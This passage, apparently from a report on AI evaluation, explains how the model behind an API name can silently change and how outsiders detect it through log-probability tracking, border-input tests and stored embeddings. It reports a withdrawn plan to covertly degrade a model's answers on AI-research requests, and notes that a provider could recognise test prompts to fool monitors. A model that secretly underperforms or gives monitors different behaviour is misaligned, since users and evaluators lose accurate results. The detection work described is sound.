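Anthropic's names are confusing in a different way, because the company changed its convention. For older models, a name such as claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved these aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release. From the 4.6 generation onward, names have no date, so claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same form as the older aliases but refers to one fixed snapshot.

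Providers decide when an alias moves, and they document the change. Moving it is reasonable because many customers want improvements without editing their software, and every old version that stays available needs servers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* explains that the company regularly retires older models as it launches safer and more capable ones, and that it emails active users first. An alias does no harm to a published score if the submitter recorded the snapshot behind it. Otherwise, once the alias moves, the score is listed under a name that refers to a different model.

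### A dated name that moved

A date in a model's name helps only if the provider keeps that name attached to the same model. In spring 2025 Google offered a preview model called gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. In May it released a newer version, 05-06, and announced in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the 03-25 version "now points to the most recent version (05-06)". Google presented the change as a convenience that would give developers better coding and fewer errors when the model called outside functions, at the same price and with no action on their part.

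Many developers objected to the change in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a long thread on Google's developer forum, arguing that a dated name should always lead to the same model. One cited a public benchmark of how well models remember long stories, on which the March model had scored 90% with texts of 120,000 tokens. After the switch, the benchmark's chart showed nearly the same, lower score for both dated preview names. An experimental endpoint that Google had not redirected still showed the old, higher score.

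The same thread describes a test on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Users set a fixed seed and a temperature of zero, then compared the text, log probabilities and token counts returned under each name. On Vertex AI, the 03-25 name still gave different output from the 05-06 name, and its output matched the experimental endpoint's. If they were right, the same dated name pointed to different models on two Google services. A leaderboard record would then have to include the platform as well as the name.

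Google and its critics may both have been right about quality, since a new version can be better at coding and worse at recalling long texts. On a leaderboard, a redirect like this could raise one score and lower another. Google announced the change in a blog post, but only on the day it happened, which gives reviewers no time to run the old model one last time. The 05-06 name was also redirected. In the forum thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a user who had noticed worse answers asked what had happened, and a reply confirmed that the name now led to gemini-2.5-pro.

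That user learned of the redirect only by asking. Outsiders who monitor endpoints have also detected changes behind names that stayed the same.

### Lower precision and heavy load

Running a large model is expensive, and quantization is one of the simplest ways to cut the cost. Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. At 8 bits, they take up 405 gigabytes and fit. Meta, the model's developer, released an 8-bit version in 2024 so that it could run on a single server, and put "FP8" in its name, so a leaderboard could list it separately.

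A hosting company could make the same saving without telling anyone. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider that charges for the full model but serves a quantized or smaller one keeps the difference. A company that resells access to someone else's model could do the same. Cai and colleagues also give a less cynical reason, which is that a provider may send some requests to a less busy variant when the servers for one model are overloaded. A customer might prefer that to an error message, but a leaderboard would then publish a score for a mixture of models.

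If a provider sends a fraction q of the requests to a substitute, the expected score on a simple benchmark is

expected score = (1 − q) × a + q × b

where a is the named model's accuracy and b is the substitute's. With a = 70%, b = 60% and q = 0.2, the score is 68%. A provider that wanted to hide the substitution could recognise the questions of well-known benchmarks and send only those to the genuine model. The published score would then be 70% and every rerun would confirm it, while ordinary customers got something worse.

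These incentives do not show that a particular company has done this. Anthropic stated in its 2025 post-mortem that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025, *A postmortem of three recent issues*).

Providers also change their serving software for ordinary engineering reasons. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40% faster for API customers and that the weights were unchanged. New serving software may alter some answers through rounding, but it should have little effect on the average score. OpenAI also sells several speeds under one model name, such as an "Ultrafast" mode for GPT-6 Astra. A record with only the model's name does not show which mode the submitter chose.

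Google dealt with a shortage of capacity more openly. In September 2026 it restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before, and said it would keep serving the models to those customers. The models stayed the same for existing users, but a reviewer with a new account could no longer rerun the evaluation behind a published Gemini 2.5 score.

### When another model answers

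Sometimes a provider deliberately passes a request to another model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier blocks a request, API customers by default receive a refusal labelled with its category. They can also ask Anthropic to retry blocked requests on another model, either one they name or one that Anthropic recommends for the category.

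The response names the model that answered, so evaluators can detect a fallback. After a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic sends its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour, as long as they still allow fallback. An agent that triggers a classifier on step 3 of a 40-step task might therefore complete most of the task with the other model. Anthropic doesn't publish which fallback it recommends for each model, and its choices change. In June 2026 it sent flagged biology requests for Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, but by August it was sending them to the newer Opus 5.

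According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the evaluation software Inspect, the software records the requested model, the model that answered and the number of fallbacks for each task. Without a fallback, a refused task typically scores zero, which looks the same as a real failure. Testers can set Inspect to report an error instead.

How an evaluator treats refusals can change the score substantially. Suppose a cybersecurity benchmark has 100 tasks, the classifier blocks 20 of them, and Fable 5 solves 64 of the other 80. If refusals count as failures, the score is 64%. If a fallback model solves half of the blocked tasks, the score is 74%. If the evaluator drops the blocked tasks, it is 80%. All three results could appear under the name claude-fable-5.

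Anthropic says it uses the classifiers because misuse of a powerful model in biology could be catastrophic, and the fallback model is less able to help an attacker. It acknowledges that harmless work can also trigger them. The company told customers each time a fallback happened, so a careful submitter can report the fallbacks.

OpenAI was slower to tell people about a similar arrangement. In February 2026, a paying user of its coding tool Codex noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on the program's logs and, in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), posted a line in which the response's model field read "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". OpenAI was rerouting some users because of its cybersecurity checks. In a message quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on its forum, OpenAI promised that Codex would later notify users when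 they were rerouted, and explained how to verify their identity and regain access.

So OpenAI knew which model had responded, and the response contained the right name, but someone using Codex normally would not have seen it. A benchmark run through Codex that day could have produced a score for GPT-5.2 under the name of its successor. On the API, OpenAI may instead temporarily withdraw access to the model and return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. This is less convenient for the customer but better for a leaderboard, because the error shows that the named model did not answer.

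### Hidden limits on Fable 5

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could not see. It covered requests for help building frontier language models, such as work on training pipelines or chip design. Anthropic described the safeguard in the original system card, the technical document it published with the model (quoted in Willison, 2026). It would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on these requests by changing the prompt, by steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in some direction) or by parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights. The customer would still get an answer from Fable 5 rather than a different model, but the answer would be deliberately less useful.

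Anthropic argued that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing the ban this way avoided speeding up the companies most willing to break it. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to Fortune (2026), critics objected that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them it won't.

A change to 0.03% of requests, averaged over all traffic, would not matter for most benchmarks, but a benchmark can consist entirely of the kind of request that the safeguard targeted. On a test of AI research skills, the safeguard could have affected most of the tasks. The evaluator would have recorded a low score without knowing whether Fable 5 lacked the skill or Anthropic had restricted it.

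Two days after the system card came out, Anthropic changed course and apologised. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anthropic now called the choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, or return a reason for the refusal on the API. The original limits had been publicly documented, but the document did not help evaluators work out which answers had been affected.

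### Changes to system prompts and defaults

A few lines of instructions can change a model's score even when its weights stay the same. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy in Claude Code, its coding tool. It added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in the final response, unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, these tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after adding it.

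The same investigation found two earlier problems. In March Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to freeze. Later that month a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The company fixed both in April. It had told users about the new default in a message in the program, but discovered the bug only after users complained.

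Anthropic said that none of the three changes affected its API. Opus 4.6 would therefore have scored as usual on a benchmark run directly through the API, but might have scored lower on one run in Claude Code during those weeks. Leaderboards often list Claude Code as the scaffold for a result, so they need to record its version and effort setting as well as the model's name.

The best-known system prompt failures involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) counts three incidents in 2025 and attributes them to rogue employees or bad updates. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI executive blamed an employee who had added it without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide"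 in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, and began to publish its system prompts. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages after an update that was live for about 16 hours. xAI apologised and said the update was independent of the underlying language model.

In all three cases, the company explained what had happened after the public had noticed. xAI's account of the July incident separates the model's weights from the surrounding system, but people on X interacted with both at once. A benchmark run through xAI's API would normally use the evaluator's own system prompt, so these incidents probably had little effect on published scores. But a safety test of Grok on X could have given very different results from one day to the next.

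Providers can avoid this ambiguity by giving a changed system its own name. In November 2026 OpenAI released healthcare versions of several models. Each combines the model with software designed for clinical questions and a search index of medical sources. Names such as gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare let a leaderboard list these versions separately.

### Faults

A provider can also serve a worse model by accident. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed an image-encoding bug that had weakened both models' understanding of pictures, and recommended that customers who used images rerun their evaluations. A leaderboard that tested the models on launch day could have published visual scores that were too low. When OpenAI fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4 in March, it told customers that quality might improve and that they didn't need to do anything,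 but anyone with a published image score for GPT-5.4 would still have had a reason to rerun the test.

Anthropic's faults in the summer of 2025 lasted much longer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs in a service that ran across three hardware platforms. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. The other two corrupted some outputs, for example with stray foreign characters, and made the system choose worse tokens.

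Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates two of the problems. One affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more common from 29 August. The other affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3. In the worst hour, the routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The Decoder reported Anthropic's admission that the bugs had gone unnoticed inside the company for too long. Anthropic opened a public incident in early September and published a detailed account on 17 September.

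Anthropic did not publish how much accuracy the misrouted requests lost, so suppose that a model normally scores 70% on a test and that a misrouted request has a 50% chance of a right answer. If 16% of requests are misrouted (q = 0.16 in the mixture formula), the expected score is 66.8%, a drop of 3.2 points. Two runs of the correct model on a 500-question test can differ by more than that, so a reviewer would probably have missed the fault, even in the hour when it affected the most requests.

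Agents are more exposed to misrouting because they make many requests per task. Anthropic's routing tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so misrouting affected fewer tasks, but affected them more heavily, than if each request had been routed independently. With independent routing and a 16% chance of error per request, more than four in five tasks with ten requests would have included at least one misrouted request. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted.

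The rate of misrouting also depended on the platform. Anthropic reported that it affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A submitter using Anthropic's own API and a reviewer using Vertex AI could have requested the same model name on the same day and got different scores, and only the reviewer's would have reflected the model working properly.

### A special version for the leaderboard

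In all the cases so far, a provider changed a service that people were already using. A company can also give the leaderboard one model and the public another. The best-known example involved LMArena, a site where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to calculate ratings similar to those in chess.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and announced an LMArena rating of 1417, which put it in second place. The tested model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a different version from the one whose weights people could download. Meta described it in a footnote to its chart as "optimized for conversationality". Researchers who compared the two noticed that the LMArena version wrote much longer answers and used many more emojis.

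LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could judge the answers themselves. It said Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected from providers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experimented with all kinds of custom variants, and that this one was optimised for chat and also performed well on LMArena. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later.

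Meta had disclosed the difference, but only in a footnote and in a name that few readers of a ranking would examine. LMArena had correctly counted real votes, but readers took a rating for one set of weights as evidence about another. LMArena changed its policies after the incident to make its evaluations fairer and easier to reproduce. Because the released model had open weights, anyone could compare it with the one on the site. If both versions had been available only through an API, the mismatch would have been harder to find.

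*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, reports that a few large companies could test many private variants on LMArena before a release and choose which result to make public. It identifies 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. It estimates that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. More data about what visitors ask and prefer could help a company adapt its models to the site.

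Picking the best of many variants inflates a rating in the same way as picking the best random seeds. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the 27 ratings would, by chance, be about 10 points above the true value on average. If the variants differ in quality, the company may also have found a better model, which is a normal part of development. The rating is then fair as long as the company releases that same variant and bases its rating on new votes instead of the ones used to choose it.

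LMArena disputed the paper, saying that the analysis contained factual errors, that LMArena's policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024, and that any provider could submit models. It did not consider the process unfair because one company chose to submit more tests than another. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public could not use. That is a reasonable argument for leaving private variants out of the ranking, but readers would still need to know how many there were. Singh, Nan and colleagues recommended limiting the number of private variants per provider and banning the withdrawal of scores.

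People disagreed about which model had produced the results reported for Reflection 70B. Matt Shumer, head of the company behind the writing tool HyperWrite, announced the model in September 2024, calling it the best open-weight model in the world. Outsiders who ran the uploaded weights got much worse results than he had reported. He blamed problems with the upload and offered access through an API, which gave better results. Some users then found signs that the API was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

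Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem in October. Chaudhary denied that the API had ever used another provider's model, but admitted that the team should not have launched without testing or made such large claims. The post-mortem also reported a bug in the evaluation code. To check mathematical answers, the code used an outside language model to compare two expressions, and counted the answer as correct if that model returned an error. Without the bug, the score on the MATH benchmark was about 70% instead of 79%.

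Chaudhary released the weights, training data and evaluation code so that others could check the corrected scores. Nobody could check the API, because the service people had tested in September no longer existed.

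## Can outsiders tell that the model behind an API has changed?

Someone without access to a model's weights can still test whether the model has changed. They send a set of requests, save the responses, send the same requests again later and test whether the new responses differ from the old ones by more than chance. This works for proprietary models because it doesn't require a second copy of the model. But the first set of responses is the only reference, so if a provider named a large model and served a smaller one from the first day, later comparisons would not reveal the substitution.

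### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. In one task, the models had to think step by step and decide whether each of 1,000 numbers, half prime and half composite, was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

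The June version of GPT-4 had mostly stopped writing out its steps. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four, and it called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, though only half of them were.

An earlier version of the study tested only primes, which made the June model look even worse. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the drop disappeared. Their *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour, since a model may be able to do something but not do it in response to a particular prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later said that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that behaviour had changed on certain prompts.

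The results on the balanced set of numbers weaken this criticism, because the March model could tell primes from composites when it wrote out its steps. But without the instruction to do so, it scored only 59.6%, against 51.0% for the June model, so most of the drop came from the June model not following the instruction. James Zou, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

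A leaderboard score goes out of date in either case. But Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI had openly dated, so they did not catch a provider changing a model silently. A 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues comes closer to doing so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that they tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name that OpenAI could point at newer versions, and that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

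### Ordinary variation can look like drift

Before blaming a provider for a difference, a tester needs to know how much the endpoint varies when nothing has changed. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes a project that sent 100 saved requests to a model that ranked answers, then sent the same requests again 24 hours later. Only 78 of the rankings matched, and the researchers mistakenly called this "overnight drift". When they repeated the requests five times on each of two days, the median agreement was 0.805 within a day and 0.800 between days, so waiting overnight had made almost no difference.

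Chen and colleagues also asked the same version of a model the same questions again, and its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Between March and June, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers changed on one of their maths tasks, far more than ordinary variation can explain.

Repeatedly running a whole benchmark is an expensive way to watch for changes. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A cheaper test has to get more information from each request.

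### Log probability tracking

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues send the API the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They ignore the token and record the log probabilities that the API returns for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the method compares averages over many requests.

For each token i, let aᵢ be its average log probability in the earlier responses and bᵢ its average in the later ones. With n tokens, the test statistic is the mean absolute difference:

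S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

If a token is missing from a response because it was not among the most likely ones, the method gives it the lowest log probability in that response. Here is an invented example with two tokens:

| Token | Earlier average | Later average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Second | −2.40 | −2.10 | 0.30 |

S is (0.05 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.175. The first token's probability went from about 90% to 86%, and the second's from 9% to 12%.

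The tester uses a permutation test to check whether 0.175 is more than ordinary fluctuation. Suppose there are ten responses from each date. The program mixes all 20, splits them at random into two groups of ten and calculates S. It repeats this 1,000 times. If the endpoint has not changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, so random groups should often differ as much as the real ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least 0.175. If only 4 of the 1,000 shuffles reach that value, p is 0.004, which is strong evidence of a change. If 300 do, p is 0.3, and fluctuation could easily explain the difference.

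This test requires fewer queries when log probabilities are available. Someone who saw only the chosen tokens would have to notice that the first one now appeared 86% of the time instead of 90%. They would need about 830 replies from each date to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% threshold.

### Laboratory results

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered copies of each by training it a little further (fine-tuning), deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They measured how well S detected the changes using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen comparison of the original with an altered copy gives a higher S than a randomly chosen comparison of the original with itself. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect test would score 1.

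| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of sampling every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares longer replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges for the first two methods overlap, but their costs differ greatly. Log probability tracking was also much better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra questions required the removal of one in 16 and Model Equality Testing required half. Longer prompts improved the AUC by only about 0.01. All three methods detected LoRA fine-tuning poorly. In this experiment, a single training step with LoRA changed the weights thousands of times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

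### A field study of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. At each point they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. These thresholds are strict enough to exclude the example above, which had an S of 0.175, however small its p-value. They might also have missed a provider moving its traffic to a new model over several weeks, because each day would have looked much like the one before.

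The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the monitored endpoints came from companies that host such models. OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and xAI accounted for 37 of the monitored endpoints and three of the changes, or about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 1.1 for the other seven providers. Adjusted for the number of endpoints, open-weight models changed about four times as often, although the raw counts differ by a factor of about eleven.

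The study detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although its average rate would have meant about six. Azure, which also serves OpenAI's models, had two detected changes, including one on GPT-4o. The OpenAI result is evidence against large, sudden changes during those months, but it does not rule out small ones.

Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about the earlier ones in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. *Silent Updates* (2026) studies this lack of disclosure and warns that the system named in compliance documents may not be the one customers use.

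The method also depends on providers returning log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which made the test more expensive because it needs only one. A provider could also evade the test by recognising the repeated "x" and continuing to send those requests to the old model.

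### What counts as a change?

A statistical test can show that an endpoint's output has changed, but not why. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer. On a Crusoe endpoint for DeepSeek R1, a different token became the most likely reply.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that needs no log probabilities. Every few hours it sends an endpoint 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, converts the replies into vectors and compares them with an earlier batch. In December 2025 it flagged a model hosted by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The service had changed, but a leaderboard would have been wrong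 to conclude that Parasail had replaced the model.

In laboratory tests, Stability Monitor detected a new model family, a new version, lower numerical precision and different serving software at the next check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, it monitored commercial endpoints for the open-weight model Kimi K2. It found no changes on the service run by Moonshot, the model's developer, but raised an alarm at nearly every check of DeepInfra's. An endpoint like that may always be moving between different machines, in which case it has no single date of change.

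OpenAI offered a more direct signal, a field called system_fingerprint that identifies the configuration behind each response. Developers were supposed to treat a new value as a sign that something had changed. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these values for six model names over two months, using the same prompt and settings each time. Even the four names that referred to dated snapshots each returned between 37 and 163 different values.

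One of those snapshots, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, had 129 fingerprints in spring 2026. Log probability tracking had shown no change in it between June and December 2025. The periods don't overlap, but together the results suggest that most new fingerprints come from routine differences between servers that hardly affect the answers. The fingerprint field was more useful for identifying which snapshot an alias pointed to. The name gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which fits OpenAI's documentation of the alias. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

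### Prompts where two tokens are nearly tied

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., ICML 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the model's reply. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

Suppose only two tokens matter, and the first token's logit is higher than the second's by a gap g. At temperature T, the chance of getting the first token is

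P = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

The table shows what happens if a small update to the model raises the gap by 0.01.

| Temperature | Tied tokens (gap from 0 to 0.01) | Clear favourite (gap from 1 to 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% to 50.2% | 73.1% to 73.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% to 73.1% | about 100% both times |
| 0.001 | 50.0% to over 99.9% | about 100% both times |

At an ordinary temperature, the update has almost no visible effect on the output for either prompt. At a very low temperature, it has a large effect only if the tokens were tied before the update, in which case an even split becomes a nearly certain answer.

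The paper proves this for any number of tokens. In the two-token case, the strength of the signal in one reply, relative to random noise, is proportional to P(1 − P) / T². As T approaches zero, the signal grows without limit if the tokens are tied, because P(1 − P) stays at 1/4. If one token is clearly more likely, the signal vanishes because P(1 − P) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows.

Exact ties should almost never occur in theory. They are common in practice because computers round the logits and because small fluctuations on the server can tip a close contest either way. B3IT uses this to find them:

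1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that get more than one answer.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each token appears.
3. At every later check, send each of the five prompts three times and compare the replies with the record.

If a prompt still splits evenly between two tokens, three replies to it will all match a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. So if all three replies match for every prompt, the endpoint has very probably changed, even though the check took only 15 requests.

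On altered copies of nine open-weight models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other method that used only the models' replies reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT also detected a single step of fine-tuning fairly well, with an AUC of 0.87.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts, and on 78% with 2,000 prompts and extra spending on models that reason before they answer. They had chosen endpoints with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so the figure may differ for the most expensive models. B3IT could not work at all for two models on Amazon Bedrock because they reasoned before answering and the API did not show the reasoning.

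The results also depended on the host. In an earlier search of 93 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API but none for the same model on Bedrock. Border inputs for one model rarely work for another, so after a real change the tester may have to search for new ones.

They monitored 53 endpoints from that earlier search once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the replies stayed close to the original record for at least four days and then stayed different from it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. One was Together AI's endpoint for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The company confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected that name to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on 29 January. Two other endpoints, both for a version of DeepSeek V3, may have changed for a similar reason. The changes at the remaining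 five have no public explanation.

### Storing vectors for an embedding API

Neither method works on an embedding API, which returns a vector and no tokens. As a simpler check, MTEB could save a model's vectors for some fixed sentences when someone submits it, then send the same sentences again later and compare the new vectors with the saved ones. There seems to be no published study of how embedding APIs change over time, so support for this check comes from reasoning and a few small tests.

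People who use these APIs already have trouble telling whether a model has changed. In *Has text-embedding-3-small changed?*, a user who was getting quite different results asked whether OpenAI had changed the model between 26 and 29 March 2026. Another user replied that the embedding models had not changed in quite some time, and suggested looking for changes in the code. Comparing a few saved vectors with new ones for the same text could have settled the question.

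In *Have there been changes in text-embedding-ada-002-v2?*, the user had old vectors for about 100 Dutch sentences. In the first one they compared, 30 numbers had changed sign and one had changed by a factor of 54. These differences don't necessarily mean that the vector as a whole changed much, because many of the numbers in a vector are close to zero, where a tiny shift can flip the sign. In *Non-deterministic embedding results using text-embedding-ada-002*, another user sent the same text twice in a row, and one number differed by a factor of more than 13, although the two vectors as a whole were only 0.4% apart.

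Cosine similarity, which MTEB uses to compare texts, is a better measure because it takes the whole vector into account. For vectors of length one, it is related to the distance d between them by

cos = 1 − d²/2

One practitioner's blog post, tianpan.co's *the embedding deprecation that halved your retrieval recall without a deploy* (2026), recommends storing vectors for 20 to 50 strings and raising an alarm if the similarity falls below a threshold such as 0.9999. Wang and Tallent provide figures for judging that threshold. Their three models gave identical vectors whenever they repeated a run with the same settings. The table sets the shifts they measured between number formats beside the API's own variation:

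| Comparison | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers against the 16-bit format FP16 | 0.0006 | 0.9999998 |
| Same text sent twice to text-embedding-ada-002 (largest of three results) | 0.0041 | 0.999992 |
| 32-bit numbers against the 16-bit format BF16 | 0.0063 | 0.99998 |
| Suggested alarm threshold | 0.0141 | 0.9999 |

A threshold of 0.9999 would therefore ignore the API's normal variation, but it would also miss a switch to either 16-bit format. That may be acceptable for a leaderboard, because shifts this small rarely change a ranking. A switch to a new model should be easy to detect. Separately trained models arrange the numbers in their vectors in unrelated ways, so their vectors for the same sentence would normally have a similarity far below 0.9999.

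Some endpoints give more consistent results than others. A user in *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference* found that repeated calls to text-embedding-3-small agreed to at least 0.999997. For that endpoint, a leaderboard could set a stricter threshold and perhaps notice a switch to BF16. Leaderboards would do best to measure each endpoint's variation first and set its threshold from that.

A practical version of the check might work like this:

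1. The submitter saves the vectors from the benchmark run and uploads them with the results.
2. The maintainers pick 50 of the texts at random and send each one ten times, on several different days. This shows whether the endpoint still matches the one that produced the score, and how much it normally varies.
3. Every month they send the 50 texts again and compare the new vectors with the stored ones.
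4. If the similarity falls below the normal range, they repeat the check the next day and then rerun a few benchmark tasks.

Choosing the texts after the run makes it harder for a provider to prepare for the check, because any of thousands of passages could be among the 50. But once the maintainers have sent the same texts several times, the provider could recognise them and return saved vectors. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing test prompts into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that changes over time. If the vectors for the public texts still match and those for the private texts do not, the provider may have adapted to the public set. An MTEB submission already contains enough vectors for the maintainers to use a fresh private set every month.

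The requests must also match in other ways. A Voyage user reported in *the same text but return the different vectors* that the vector for "hello" changed when the request also contained "nice to meet you", so each text should go in its own request. A reply in *Why `OpenAI Embedding` return different vectors for the same text input?* mentions differences between OpenAI's endpoint and Azure's for the same model, so the check should always use the same host. The thread's original poster noticed that the API seemed to choose at random from a small set of vectors. If so, a single stored vector could cause false alarms, so it would be safer to keep all ten and compare each new vector with the closest one.

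A monthly check can still miss a temporary fault. In *Random 384 dimension embeddings from text-embedding-3-small*, users reported that OpenAI's API sometimes returned embeddings of 384 numbers instead of the usual 1,536, then went back to normal. Another user could not reproduce the problem.

Neither storage nor price is likely to be an obstacle. Ten copies of 50 vectors with 1,536 numbers each take up about 3 megabytes. If the texts average 200 tokens, sending all 50 once costs about a tenth of a cent at the price OpenAI's guide lists for text-embedding-3-large.

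The score could still be correct after an alarm. If a provider applied the same rotation to all its vectors, every stored vector would fail the check, but the similarities between texts and the rankings would stay the same. The maintainers could test for this without sending more requests, by comparing the 1,225 similarities between pairs of the 50 texts before and after the change. If the similarities had changed too, they would need to rerun the benchmark.

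## Can outsiders tell whether an API serves the model it names?

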